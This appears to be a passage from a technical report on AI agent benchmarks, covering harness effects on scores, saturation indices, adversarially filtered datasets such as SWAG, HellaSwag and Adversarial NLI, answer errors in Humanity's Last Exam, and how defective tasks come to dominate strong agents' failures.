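All four agents do worse on the Hard tasks, but by different amounts. Gemini beats Sonnet by 4 points on the ordinary tasks and trails it by 29 on the Hard ones. A builder using Gemini as the reference agent would therefore think the Hard tasks far harder than the rest, while one using Sonnet would see only a small difference.

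The contrast may be somewhat exaggerated. A task qualified as Hard if at least two of five model families failed it, which counts against any model whose failures helped to select the tasks. Time limits also contributed, since 13 of Gemini's 33 failures came in attempts that used up the 50 minutes allowed. The models also ran in different harnesses, with Gemini and Inkling in mini-SWE-agent and the other two in their developers' own.

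### The same order at a different level

Rank correlation does not measure whether two groups of agents have similar pass rates. If one group fails three tasks 20%, 50% and 80% of the time, and a better group fails them 2%, 10% and 40% of the time, the rank correlation is still 1.

According to Lee and colleagues, the reported pass rate on SWE-bench Verified rose from 33.2% in 2024 to 80.9% by early 2026, while the tasks' order of difficulty stayed much the same between earlier and later submissions. The average moved from "hard" to "easy" on the bands that OpenThoughts-TBLite uses for single tasks, although the tasks did not change.

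*DARE* had the same trouble predicting the level of failure rates. Lee and colleagues converted predicted orders into failure rates using the results of two anchor agents, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o in the SWE-agent harness, and compared them with the failure rates of all the other agents. Of their four task sets, SWE-bench Verified had the highest rank correlation, 0.621, but also the largest mean absolute error, 25 percentage points. The median observed failure rate was 24% for tasks with a predicted rate of 40 to 60%, and 48% for those with a predicted rate of 60 to 80%. This is probably because the anchors were weaker than many of the other agents. Builders who describe a task set by the pass rate of one older or smaller model also risk overestimating how often stronger agents will fail.

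Predicted difficulty can also be a poor guide to how a particular agent will perform. In a later experiment, Lee and colleagues chose nine tasks with predicted failure rates of at least 60% and ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 on each 25 times. It failed only 45% of attempts overall, and its failure rate on individual tasks ranged from 24 to 92%.

### Agreement for the wrong reasons

Agents may also fail the same task because the task is defective. Dan and colleagues repaired the instructions of 27 tasks. On 18 of them, every agent they had run on the old version had failed. After the repairs, all the frontier agents solved 15 of those 18. Before the repairs, counting failures would have placed these tasks among the hardest in the benchmark.

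*DARE* has a similar weakness. For its experiments with repeated runs, Lee and colleagues kept only 118 of the 300 tasks in SWE-bench-Live Lite, a newer set of the same kind, requiring that the issue description match the tests and that the reference solution pass. But they had calculated and predicted difficulty on all 300, so their predictions may partly reflect the chance that a task is faulty.

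Krsteski and Meyer suggest looking for flawed tasks among those that are much harder or easier than their features predict. One SWE-bench Verified task had a pass rate of 9% and was harder than at least 90% of the benchmark, although its predicted difficulty was close to average. OpenAI had already found in an audit that the task's instruction left out necessary information. Another task was easier than predicted, with a pass rate of 72%. OpenAI had discussed it in the same audit as a case of contamination, where models may have seen the solution in training. Both cases fit the idea, but two examples chosen from a published audit can't show how often the method would raise false alarms. Its predictions have a rank correlation of 0.399, so many of the tasks it flags will just be badly predicted.

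### How much the harness changes

A reference agent includes a harness, and published estimates of how much the harness affects scores vary widely. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro in a standardized harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. *Doc2Harness* (2026) cites Claw-SWE-Bench, a benchmark on which the choice of harness changed scores by 27.4 points and the choice of model by 29.4.

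Liu and Han distrust such gaps because most come from single runs and the harnesses may not be equally well connected to the benchmark. In the Claw-SWE-Bench study, one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a full one. Liu and Han therefore compared harness swaps with reruns of the same agent. On the 45 long tasks, switching among Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode changed 13% of results in the median case, the same as rerunning. On a larger set of 445 tasks, they could show that eight of twelve differences between harnesses were no more than 5 points. A single run would have been misleading for one model, whose three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of one another in the first run, while two of them differed by a statistically significant 3.4 points in the second.

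Other controlled comparisons mostly agree. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) found gaps of 0 to 8 points on 50 terminal tasks, and only the largest was clearly beyond chance. Dan and colleagues found spreads of 0.9 and 1.7 points for two models and 7.5 for a third, Inkling.

The large effects tend to occur in particular pairings of model and harness. In Liu and Han's experiment, OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points with Qwen3.8-27B, probably because of a limit on the length of a single response. When the model reached the limit, Claude Code prompted it to continue, but OpenCode did not. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the 45 long tasks, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tried four models in three harnesses on 58 chains of coding tasks and compared the results with those from mini-SWE-agent. Between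 67 and 90% of the verdicts stayed the same, but GLM-5.3-Flash scored 29.3 points lower in one harness. In all three harnesses, it was far more likely than in mini-SWE-agent to break tests that it was supposed to leave working.

*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) makes the widest comparison, running ten models in seven harnesses on 274 general office and software tasks. It gives partial credit for finished parts of a task. For nine of the models, the average score varied by 5.0 to 9.5 points between the best and worst harness. For Qwen3.8-27B it varied by 39.2 points, from 65.1 in OpenCode to 25.9 in Goose, partly because Qwen kept calling a file-reading tool that Goose doesn't have. Other models in Goose read text files through the command line.

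Full credit, which requires every part of a task to succeed, is closer to a pass rate. GLM-5.3's full-credit rate ranged from 22.3% in Codex to 35.8% in OpenCode. Changing the harness could also reverse the order of two models. In Claude Code, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 23.0% and Qwen3.8-27B scored 28.8%, but in Hermes, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 32.1% and Qwen3.8-27B scored 25.2%. Yao and colleagues ran each combination only once, so chance probably accounts for some of these differences.

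Harness effects are also larger when resources are tight. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) limited a model to 20,480 tokens of context, very little for a coding agent, and 480 seconds per attempt. The number of solved tasks rose from 43 to 72 out of 169 when the harness shortened old results and reacted when the model got stuck. Tools chosen to suit each task can also help. On the nine difficult tasks in *DARE*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 54.7% to 79.6% when Lee and colleagues added such tools, including one that points out other code affected by a change.

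A harness can affect pass rates more on some kinds of task than on others, so when a builder runs the same agent on two task sets, the difference in pass rate may partly come from the harness. With Gemma-4-31B, OpenCode led Goose by 16.0 points on the 71 tasks that Yao and colleagues tag as involving recovery, and by 3.3 points on the other tasks. With GLM-5.3-Flash, OpenCode trailed Goose by 3.8 points on the same 71 tasks. A set with many recovery tasks would therefore look harder for Gemma in Goose than in OpenCode.

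## How fast hard benchmarks saturate

Builders often assume that a benchmark with a lower best score will stay useful for longer, because models have more room to improve. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that the best models start at 0.1 to 10% on a new benchmark, and says that one on which they start at 80% is already obsolete. The paper also cites Ofir Press, the creator of SWE-bench, who suggests aiming for "-200%", meaning questions so hard that models would still score zero after improving threefold. Builders can't tell from a pass rate of zero whether they have hit that target.

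### A saturation index for 60 benchmarks

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 text benchmarks between 1 and 114 months old, including SWE-bench and two versions of Terminal-Bench. They call a benchmark saturated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score that seems attainable. Their index measures how closely the top models cluster. It uses the best score s₁, the fifth-best score s₅ and the number of questions n:

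SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n]

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

S = exp(−R²)

The index S approaches 1 as the gap between first and fifth place shrinks relative to its uncertainty, SE. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation very low if S is below 0.01, low up to 0.3, moderate up to 0.7, high up to 0.9, and very high above that. On MATH-500, a set of 500 math problems, the top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%. SE is 3.4 points, so R is 0.30 and S is 0.92.

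Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had high or very high saturation, 14 of them very high. That count depends heavily on the √n in the first formula. The usual standard error has n there, but Akhtar and colleagues use the square root to keep a few very large benchmarks from looking unsaturated because of their size. The last column below recalculates the index with n for the five benchmarks they describe in detail.

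| Benchmark | Questions | Gap between first and fifth | Published index | Index with n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 points | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 points | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 points | 0.77 | 0.0002 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 points | 0.55 | ~0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 points | 0.22 | ~0 |

The true values probably lie between the two columns. Leaderboards differ in their prompts and scoring, which adds noise that the usual formula ignores, but counting 1,000 questions as 32 is a severe discount. Across all 60 benchmarks, only 18.3% stay in the same category when n replaces √n, though the two versions have a rank correlation of 0.92. The index is therefore better for ranking benchmarks by saturation than for counting how many are saturated.

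Most design features meant to keep benchmarks useful made no clear difference to saturation. Open-ended benchmarks were about as saturated as those with fixed answer options, and benchmarks with private test data were about as saturated as public ones, although only four were private. Multilingual benchmarks seemed to resist saturation better than English ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age.

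Age and size were the most consistent predictors of saturation in a regression on all the factors together. Age had a modest effect, with 42.9% of benchmarks under two years old saturated, compared with 54.5% of those over five. The effect of size is partly built into the index. If a builder quadruples the number of questions and every score stays the same, R² doubles and an index of 0.7 drops to 0.49. More questions help to separate close models, but this result can't show that larger benchmarks last longer for any other reason.

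Akhtar and colleagues recorded the best score in each benchmark's original paper but did not check whether that score predicts saturation, so their study does not test the builders' rule.

The index can also be high when scores are far from perfect. The top models on LiveBench cluster at around 79%. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation because a new kind of model might break away from the group. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) applied the same index to benchmarks for code, math, question answering and writing. The highly saturated math benchmarks all had near-perfect top scores. Most writing benchmarks had top scores well below the maximum, and all but one were highly saturated.

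Majumdar explains this with a reliability ceiling, the share of the uncertainty about the right output that the input resolves. A math problem determines its answer, while a request for a story leaves much to the reader's taste. Supplying missing information closes part of the gap below 100%, but the part that depends on taste never closes. The pattern fits this theory, but five models could also score similarly because they share a weakness that the next generation overcomes. For agent tasks, the part of the theory about missing information is the useful one, because even a perfect agent can only guess a file format that the verifier requires but the instruction omits.

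### Where low scores went next

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the pass rate of frontier models on the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. That is a gain of 2.6 on the logit scale of item response theory. If progress on this scale were equally fast at lower scores, a benchmark that started at 5% would reach 23.3% in a little over five months, so the lower starting score would delay saturation only by that long.

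However, the pace varies a lot between benchmarks. According to Akhtar and colleagues, the best score on GPQA Diamond rose from 38.8% at its release in November 2023 to 87.7% in 2025. That gain of 2.4 logits is nearly as large as the one on SWE-Bench Pro, but it took more than twice as long. On MATH, the best score rose from 6.9% in March 2021 to 99.2% about four years later. MATH started lowest and lasted longest, as the rule predicts, but GPQA Diamond started above SWE-Bench Pro and still outlasted it. AI in general also progressed faster in some of these periods than in others.

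Two cybersecurity tests allow a fairer comparison because they cover the same pair of models. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with strong defenses and no deliberately planted way in. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports results on FrontierCyber, a set of attacks on real software and hardware, grouped into four difficulty tiers.

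| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, Easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, Medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, Hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, Elite | 0% | 0% |
| Zero Energy | 0% | 100% of completed runs |

GPT-5.6 Sol's pass rates were almost useless for predicting GPT-6 Astra's. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0% on both Zero Energy and the Elite tier, while GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on one and 0% on the other. On the Easy, Medium and Hard tiers, GPT-5.6 Sol's pass rates were within three points of one another, but GPT-6 Astra's were up to 33 points apart.

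The pass rate on Zero Energy could jump so far partly because Zero Energy is a single task. The pass rate on a set of tasks of varied difficulty usually rises gradually, but on a single network it can be between 0 and 100% only if the agent succeeds in some runs and fails in others. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the institute spent five months building the network and that its chief executive had expected it to remain unsolved for much longer. The tests did favor the attacker. *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026) notes that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, which succeeded in all 12 runs, had its safeguards switched off, faced no security team and got a head start from a setup error.

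Other benchmarks known for their difficulty have also saturated. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported 98% on the research-level math problems of FrontierMath Tier 4 and 99.9% on the interactive puzzles of ARC-AGI-3. Digital Matters' *GPT-6 Astra Scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) notes that the second figure comes from OpenAI's own harness. The same model scored 62.7% in the benchmark's standard harness, so ARC-AGI-3 is saturated for one agent but not for another that uses the same model.

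A harder benchmark can still separate models better while it lasts. Terminal-Bench compared six agents on versions 2.1 and 3.0:

| Model | Version 2.1 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 83.8% | 33.8% |
| Grok 4.5 | 79.3% | 17.8% |
| Opus 4.8 | 78.9% | 21.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 78.4% | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 75.7% | 14.3% |
| Sonnet 5 | 74.6% | 14.6% |

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), which follows 39 models on 14 benchmarks from 2019 to 2025, uses the standard deviation of scores among models from the same period to measure how well a benchmark distinguishes between them. For these six models, the standard deviation rises from 3.2 points on version 2.1 to 7.2 points on version 3.0. Most of the increase comes from Fable 5, and without it the standard deviation rises from 2.1 points to 3.3 points. The new tasks clearly separate the best model from the others, but they separate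 the other five much less.

### Ceilings below 100% and scores that overstate ability

A benchmark can saturate well below 100%. Suppose the verifiers for 20% of its tasks reject every correct solution, so the highest achievable score is 80%. An agent that passes 95% of the other tasks scores 76%, and one that passes 99% of them scores 79.2%. The better agent can gain only 0.8 more points, even though its score is 20.8 points below 100%.

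A benchmark's maximum pass rate can be higher than its share of sound tasks, because agents can pass some defective ones. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro tasks are broken, yet models reached 80.3%. Some broken tasks are easier because their tests miss part of the requested work, so incomplete solutions can pass. Others require details that the instruction leaves out, which an agent may occasionally guess. GPT-6 Astra passed about 97% of the tasks in the corrected version by Dan and colleagues. The model is newer and more capable, which explains some of the difference, but a score that high would have been hard to reach with the original defects.

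Models can also score near the maximum because they saw the test material in training. Akhtar and colleagues list contamination as a known problem of MATH-500, and they cite an analysis that found about 4.7 million benchmark samples in data that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had been exposed to. They found similar saturation on private benchmarks, but there were only four of these and models improve for many other reasons, so the comparison can't show how much contamination matters.

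GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software vulnerabilities. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 39.0% on a version rebuilt with vulnerabilities from the previous three months. Memory of published vulnerabilities could explain much of the 61-point drop, but the new ones may also be harder. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to test a model trained before either set became public.

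### Small models at the floor

While the best models were nearing the top of the scale on Terminal-Bench 2.0, small ones could hardly score on it. OpenThoughts, a project that trains open agents, found that it could not track gradual progress in small models with a benchmark made for frontier models. Nous Research's *OpenThoughts-TBLite Evaluation Environment* (2026) reports that Qwen 3 8B scores below 1% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and that many changes to such a model do not visibly change its score.

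For example, a model with a pass rate of 0.5% would pass about 2 of 445 attempts, with five attempts at each of the 89 tasks. If training doubled its odds of success, it would pass about 4, and chance alone often produces a difference that large. For a model that starts at 30% on 100 tasks, doubling the odds would raise the pass rate to 46%. With five attempts per task, that gain is more than five times its standard error.

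OpenThoughts-TBLite, introduced at the beginning of this report, is meant to give small models this kind of room. Harbor lists the OpenThoughts Agent team, Snorkel AI and Bespoke Labs as its makers. By Claude Haiku 4.5's pass rates, 40 of its 100 tasks are easy, 26 medium, 26 hard and 8 extreme, which puts Haiku's average between 41 and 69%. A much weaker model will score lower, but the tasks that are easy for Haiku are probably also among the easiest for that model, given how well the order of difficulty carries over between agents. Only a run of a small model can show whether enough of them fall near the middle of that model's range.

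Small models now score well above zero on the original benchmark too. *Don't Just Look at 42.7%* (2026) reports that Tmax-9B, a model from Ai2 and the University of Washington, scored 27.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, and that a 27-billion-parameter version scored 42.7%. Vals AI has archived Terminal-Bench 2.1, but the last six places on its leaderboard still range from 34.5% down to 10.9%. A benchmark can become useful for comparing weaker models at about the time it stops separating the best ones and its builders retire it.

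### Recovering signal near the ceiling

Two models that both pass nearly everything may still differ in how often they fail. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, set out to measure failure rates as low as 1 in 100,000. Ordinary random sampling needs roughly p/ε² runs, where p is the failure rate and ε is the desired standard error. Measuring a rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of 1 in a million would take about 10 million runs.

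They reduced this by finding the inputs on which a model tends to fail. They used math problems whose names and numbers a computer can vary to produce about 100,000 versions. On one problem about colored balls, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures came from versions with the fraction 2/7. Their method samples some versions at random, makes the values that appear in failures more likely in the next round, and repeats. It then corrects for the uneven sampling. If a value occurs in 10% of all versions but in 50% of the sample, each failure with that value counts as a fifth of a failure.

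On one problem, Kim and colleagues estimated that a majority vote over 16 answers fails 0.0254% of the time for gpt-oss-20b and 0.0614% of the time for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. On a benchmark of 500 such questions, each model would most likely score 100%, although Qwen2.5-Math-7B fails 2.4 times as often. These rates do not measure the reliability of a single answer. In the best case, the estimation method took 156 times fewer runs than random sampling.

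The method needs an easy way to produce thousands of versions of a task, and handmade terminal tasks don't have one. Builders can at least run each handmade task several times. Terminal-Bench retires a task as saturated only when every model in the latest generation of every family passes it five times out of five. An agent that fails one attempt in ten would still pass all five 59% of the time, so the rule is safe mainly because all the models have to meet it.

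Cost can distinguish agents that have the same pass rate. If failed attempts also cost money, the expected cost of a success is the average cost of an attempt divided by the pass rate. Both Astra models succeeded in every completed run of Zero Energy, but Constantin gives a median cost of $429 for GPT-6 Astra and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The median time also fell, from 42.6 to 15.4 hours, so lower prices don't explain the whole saving. Cost is also informative when pass rates are far below 100%. GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 both pass about 34% of Terminal-Bench 3.0, but Sol is about 40% cheaper and uses about half as many tokens.

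Builders can also replace the tasks. Easy tasks stop being informative first, as *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) describes, so the share of useful tasks in an unchanged set shrinks over time. For version 4.0, Terminal-Bench fixed 19 tasks and removed eight: two for saturation, two because models refused them, two because solutions were public, and two for unresolved quality or compatibility problems. Regular updates don't guarantee that a benchmark will still separate models, though. LiveBench is updated regularly, yet it had one of the highest saturation indices in the study by Akhtar and colleagues.

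Removing saturated tasks also lowers the pass rate. An agent that passes 34% of the 74 tasks in version 3.0, including the two saturated ones, would pass about 32% of the rest if the builders removed only those two.

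## Benchmarks built from what a model fails

Some benchmark builders choose a reference model before they start and keep only the questions it gets wrong. This is stricter than retiring the tasks that every model passes. The language benchmarks SWAG, HellaSwag and Adversarial NLI made this approach popular. They are now dated, but companies have used Humanity's Last Exam, which came from a similar process, to compare much newer models.

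### SWAG and HellaSwag

In a SWAG question, a model reads a video caption and the first words of the next one, then picks the most likely of four endings. Only one ending is real, and a language model wrote the other three. After a woman takes a seat at a piano, for example, the right choice is that she sets her fingers on the keys, and a wrong one is that she sits on a bench while her sister plays with a doll. Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018), in *SWAG*, selected the wrong endings by a procedure they called adversarial filtering:

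1. A language model writes 1,023 endings for each caption, and nine of them become the provisional wrong answers.
2. A second model, the filter, trains on 80% of the captions to tell real endings from machine-written ones.
3. On the other 20%, a program takes out wrong endings that the filter spots easily and puts in ones that the filter finds more convincing.
4. The program divides the captions afresh and repeats steps 2 and 3 until the filter does little better than chance.
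5. A human worker ranks the real ending among five of the survivors. The question stays if the real ending comes first or second and enough usable wrong endings remain.

The filter combined four small models that used only stylistic features, such as length and word choice. At release, the best model scored 59.2%, and a majority vote of five people scored 88%. Within months, Google's BERT model reached 86.7%.

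Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *HellaSwag*, investigated how BERT had done so well on SWAG. BERT still scored 74.8% when they hid the caption, and 60.4% when they also scrambled the words of each ending. It had mostly learned to recognize machine-written text, using clues that SWAG's small filter models were too weak to detect, so SWAG had been hard only for models not much better than its filter.

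For HellaSwag, Zellers and colleagues generated the wrong answers with a better language model, OpenAI's first GPT, and filtered them with BERT-Large. They also added how-to articles from WikiHow. BERT-Large then scored 47.3%, compared with 95.6% for people and 25% for guessing. They estimated that, without better algorithms, matching people would take a billion hours of training on one graphics card. In 2023, OpenAI reported 95.3% for GPT-4.

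The choice of filter made a large difference to these scores. On the WikiHow questions, before any human checks, BERT-Large scored about 41% when it was the filter itself and 63% when the filter was BERT-Base, a model a third of its size.

### Adversarial NLI

Natural language inference, or NLI, is the task of judging whether a statement is definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither, given a passage of text. In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) paid people to write statements that a model would misclassify. Each writer received a passage and one of the three labels, wrote a statement to fit the label, and then saw the model's prediction. If the model was right, the writer tried again, up to five times in the first round and ten times in later ones. One passage described melee weapons as being for hand-to-hand combat, unlike ranged weapons. The writer claimed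 that melee weapons are good for both hand-to-hand and ranged combat, and the model labelled this definitely correct.

When the model made an error, two other people checked the label, and a third settled any disagreement. Only confirmed errors could enter the test set. After each round, Nie and colleagues trained a stronger model on the new material and started again. The average number of tries rose from 3.4 in the first round to 6.4 in the third.

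The filter was BERT in round 1 and a group of RoBERTa models, stronger relatives of BERT, in round 3. This is how both kinds of model scored, after similar training for each row:

| Test | Filter | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, an ordinary NLI benchmark | None | 86% | 91% |
| Round 1 | BERT | 0% | 47.6% |
| Round 3 | RoBERTa | 33.4% | 20.4% |

Guessing would give 33%. Both rounds were far harder than MNLI for both models, so the writers had found weaknesses that the models share. But on round 3 the weaker model beat the stronger one by 13 points, because the writers had been trying to fool the stronger one.

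The later rounds stayed difficult for a while. In 2021, the largest versions of Microsoft's DeBERTa were the only models trained solely on ordinary NLI data that did clearly better than chance on rounds 2 and 3. By then several of the Adversarial NLI researchers had helped extend the method into Dynabench, a platform where people write new questions to fool a reference model.

### The penalty for the filtering model

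If a benchmark keeps only the questions a model fails, that model's score can't measure the benchmark's difficulty. Suppose three models each fail 200 out of 1,000 questions, and a builder keeps the 200 that model A fails. Model A now scores 0%. Model B shares half of A's failures, so it scores 50%. Model C's failures are unrelated to A's, so it fails about 40 of the 200 and scores about 80%. All three models scored 80% on the original questions, and A would score 0% on the selected 200 however easy they were for other models.

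Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured this penalty with 18 models on four existing benchmarks. They used each model in turn as the filter, training it on a small part of the training data and then fitting many simple classifiers to its internal representations of the questions. They removed test questions that most of the classifiers got right, and repeated this until few questions were left to remove. Then they tested separately trained copies of all 18 models on the remaining questions.

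Stronger filters generally left questions that were harder for every model, as a builder would hope. But the model used as the filter almost always dropped several places in the ranking, and it never rose. Only the weakest models didn't drop, because they were already at the bottom.

The rest of the ranking also became unstable. Most models scored between 80 and 90% on the full MNLI test, but after filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%. With 18 models in a narrow range just above chance, a few answers can change a model's rank. Phang and colleagues point out that this is partly to be expected from any very hard set. It is the floor effect from test theory, and a benchmark builder can deliberately produce it by filtering too hard.

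BERT-Large came first among the models tested on HellaSwag despite being the filter, but this doesn't show that it avoided a penalty for being the filter, because it had a large lead to lose. On SWAG, BERT was about 27 points ahead of the best earlier model, and on HellaSwag its lead over the same model was 14. The two benchmarks differ in other ways, so not all of that narrowing is a penalty.

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, argue that collecting a model's failures is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful benchmark. They object partly to the incentives this creates. A new model can top the leaderboard by making fewer errors than the filter model or just different ones, as model C does above, because the questions that would expose its new errors are no longer in the test. Developers could even aim for this by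 avoiding the data the filter model trained on.

Bowman and Dahl also object that filtering can reduce coverage. If the model used as the filter already has a skill that the task requires, filtering removes the questions that test it, and a later model that lacks the skill loses no points. They would rather keep an ordinary benchmark and hold occasional contests that compare how hard it is to find valid questions that each of several systems answers wrongly. The number of tries in Adversarial NLI is one such measure. It measures the model's weakness without assuming that the resulting questions make a fair test.

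### Screening for Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a project of the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, collected questions from experts in many fields and tested them on several leading models. Scale AI lists GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and o1 among them. A question with an exact answer advanced only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could advance with one correct answer, since models sometimes guess right. If four models guessed blindly among five options, requiring all of them to be wrong would reject 59% of questions on average, while allowing one correct answer would reject 18%.

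About 70,000 attempts produced 13,000 questions for human experts to review. The first public release had 3,000 questions, which the organizers later cut to 2,500.

The screening models all scored below 10% on the finished exam, which Phan and colleagues call "partially by design". They scored above zero because a model may answer a question correctly on a second try. Rerunning a screening model gives a less biased score than the screening does, although the questions are still disproportionately ones it tends to get wrong.

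Newer models score well above zero. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports scores for seven of them on the exam's text-only questions, ranging from 19.9% for Grok 4.1 to 40.4% for Gemini 3 Pro. The exam clearly separates these models, whether or not it separates the ones used to screen its questions.

### How many answers are wrong

A question with a wrong answer key will usually get through screening, however easy it is, because models that solve it correctly are marked wrong. Expert reviewers were supposed to catch such questions, but they did not have to verify a solution fully if that would take more than five minutes.

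In 2025, FutureHouse, which develops AI for scientific research, used human experts and AI to check the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. It found that published literature contradicts about 29% of the answers or shows them to be misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. FutureHouse then released a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks.

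The organizers responded with their own new reviews. Experts disagreed with the official answer on 15.4% of questions overall and on about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. Counting every question that even one expert disputed raises the 18% to 25%. Much of the gap between 18% and 29% therefore comes from how many experts have to object. The organizers also started HLE-Rolling, a version they can keep updating.

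Zhai and colleagues at Alibaba checked all 2,500 questions. Outside experts judged each question and answer, several models made eight attempts at it, and internal experts then decided whether to accept it. They accepted 668 questions unchanged. Two independent teams proposed corrections to the questions that seemed repairable, and the internal experts chose or combined these corrections to produce 1,143 revised questions. The remaining 689 are uncertain, often because the reviewers lacked the specialist knowledge to check them.

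It would be a mistake to conclude that 1,143 questions had wrong answers. Many revisions changed only the printed solution, which plays no part in scoring. The scores themselves allow a better estimate:

| Model | All questions, original | All questions, corrected | Revised questions, original | Revised questions, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
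| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

The last two columns cover only questions where the problem or the answer changed. For most models, the gain on the whole set is about 26% of the gain on these questions. If scores on the other questions stayed the same, about a quarter of the text-only exam had a problem or answer that needed correcting. Some of those corrections only fixed notation, so the share of wrong answers is probably lower, and closer to what the organizers found than one would infer from the reported number of revisions.

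All seven models also do better on the corrected questions than on the corrected exam as a whole. One possible reason is that many of these questions were never especially hard and passed the screening because of their errors. Another is that models helped check the questions and proposed some of the repairs, which may have made the new answers closer to what models tend to say.

Some corrections are also open to argument. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts text and a larger one accepts or rejects each word. One question is how often the draft is accepted when the same model does both jobs. The original answer was almost always, because the hardware computes the two passes slightly differently. The corrected answer is always, which is true of the algorithm in theory but not necessarily of a real machine.

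The errors lowered every model's score, but the seven models rank in the same order on the original and corrected exams, apart from a tie that the correction breaks. The gaps between their scores do change, with Gemini's lead over GPT-5.2 shrinking from 7 points to 5.

### The case for filtering

The best argument for filtering is that a builder who can discard easy questions with little effort gets a much smaller test with the same statistical power. Bowman and Dahl calculate that a few thousand questions are enough to detect an improvement from 80 to 81%, but that detecting one from 98 to 98.1% takes about a hundred times as many.

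Filtering can also remove questions that a model could answer without the intended skill. A simple program that only looks at words and short phrases scored 67% on SNLI, an older natural language inference benchmark where guessing gives about 34%. On SWAG, which was filtered, it scored 29%, barely above chance. Zellers and colleagues built SWAG for about 20 cents per question, including the human checks. For Humanity's Last Exam, automatic screening removed more than four in five submissions before experts reviewed the rest.

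The penalty for the filtering model is also manageable. Phang and colleagues suggest filtering with a diverse group of models, so that the penalty doesn't fall on just one. Humanity's Last Exam did this with models from three companies. They also recommend judging difficulty with models other than the filter. A builder can still use a cheap model to screen out easy questions, as long as they leave its score out of the description of the benchmark.

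A group of filters still lets bad questions through, though. In the experiments by Phang and colleagues, stronger filters left more questions on which the original human annotators had disagreed. These questions may be difficult, ambiguous or mislabeled, and the models' failures don't distinguish these cases, so people have to check them. In the first round of Adversarial NLI, 38% of the model's apparent errors were not confirmed when other people checked them. In the later rounds, against stronger models, about half were not confirmed.

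## Audits of the tasks that agents fail

As agents get stronger, they fail fewer valid tasks but still fail the ones that are impossible to pass, so defective tasks make up a larger share of their failures. Suppose 50 of a builder's 1,000 candidate tasks are so defective that every attempt fails. An agent that solves 80% of the 950 valid tasks fails 190 of them and the 50 defective ones, so defective tasks make up 21% of its failures. An agent that solves 95% of the valid tasks fails only about 48 of them, which raises the defective share to 51%. For an agent that solves 99%, the share is 84%.

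If a share d of the tasks is defective, and the agent fails all of those but solves a share p of the valid ones, defects make up d / (d + (1 − d)(1 − p)) of its failures. When both d and p are small, most failures are on valid tasks, so a low pass rate is fairly safe to read as difficulty. For example, if 5% of the tasks are defective and the agent solves 20% of the valid ones, defects account for about 6% of its failures.

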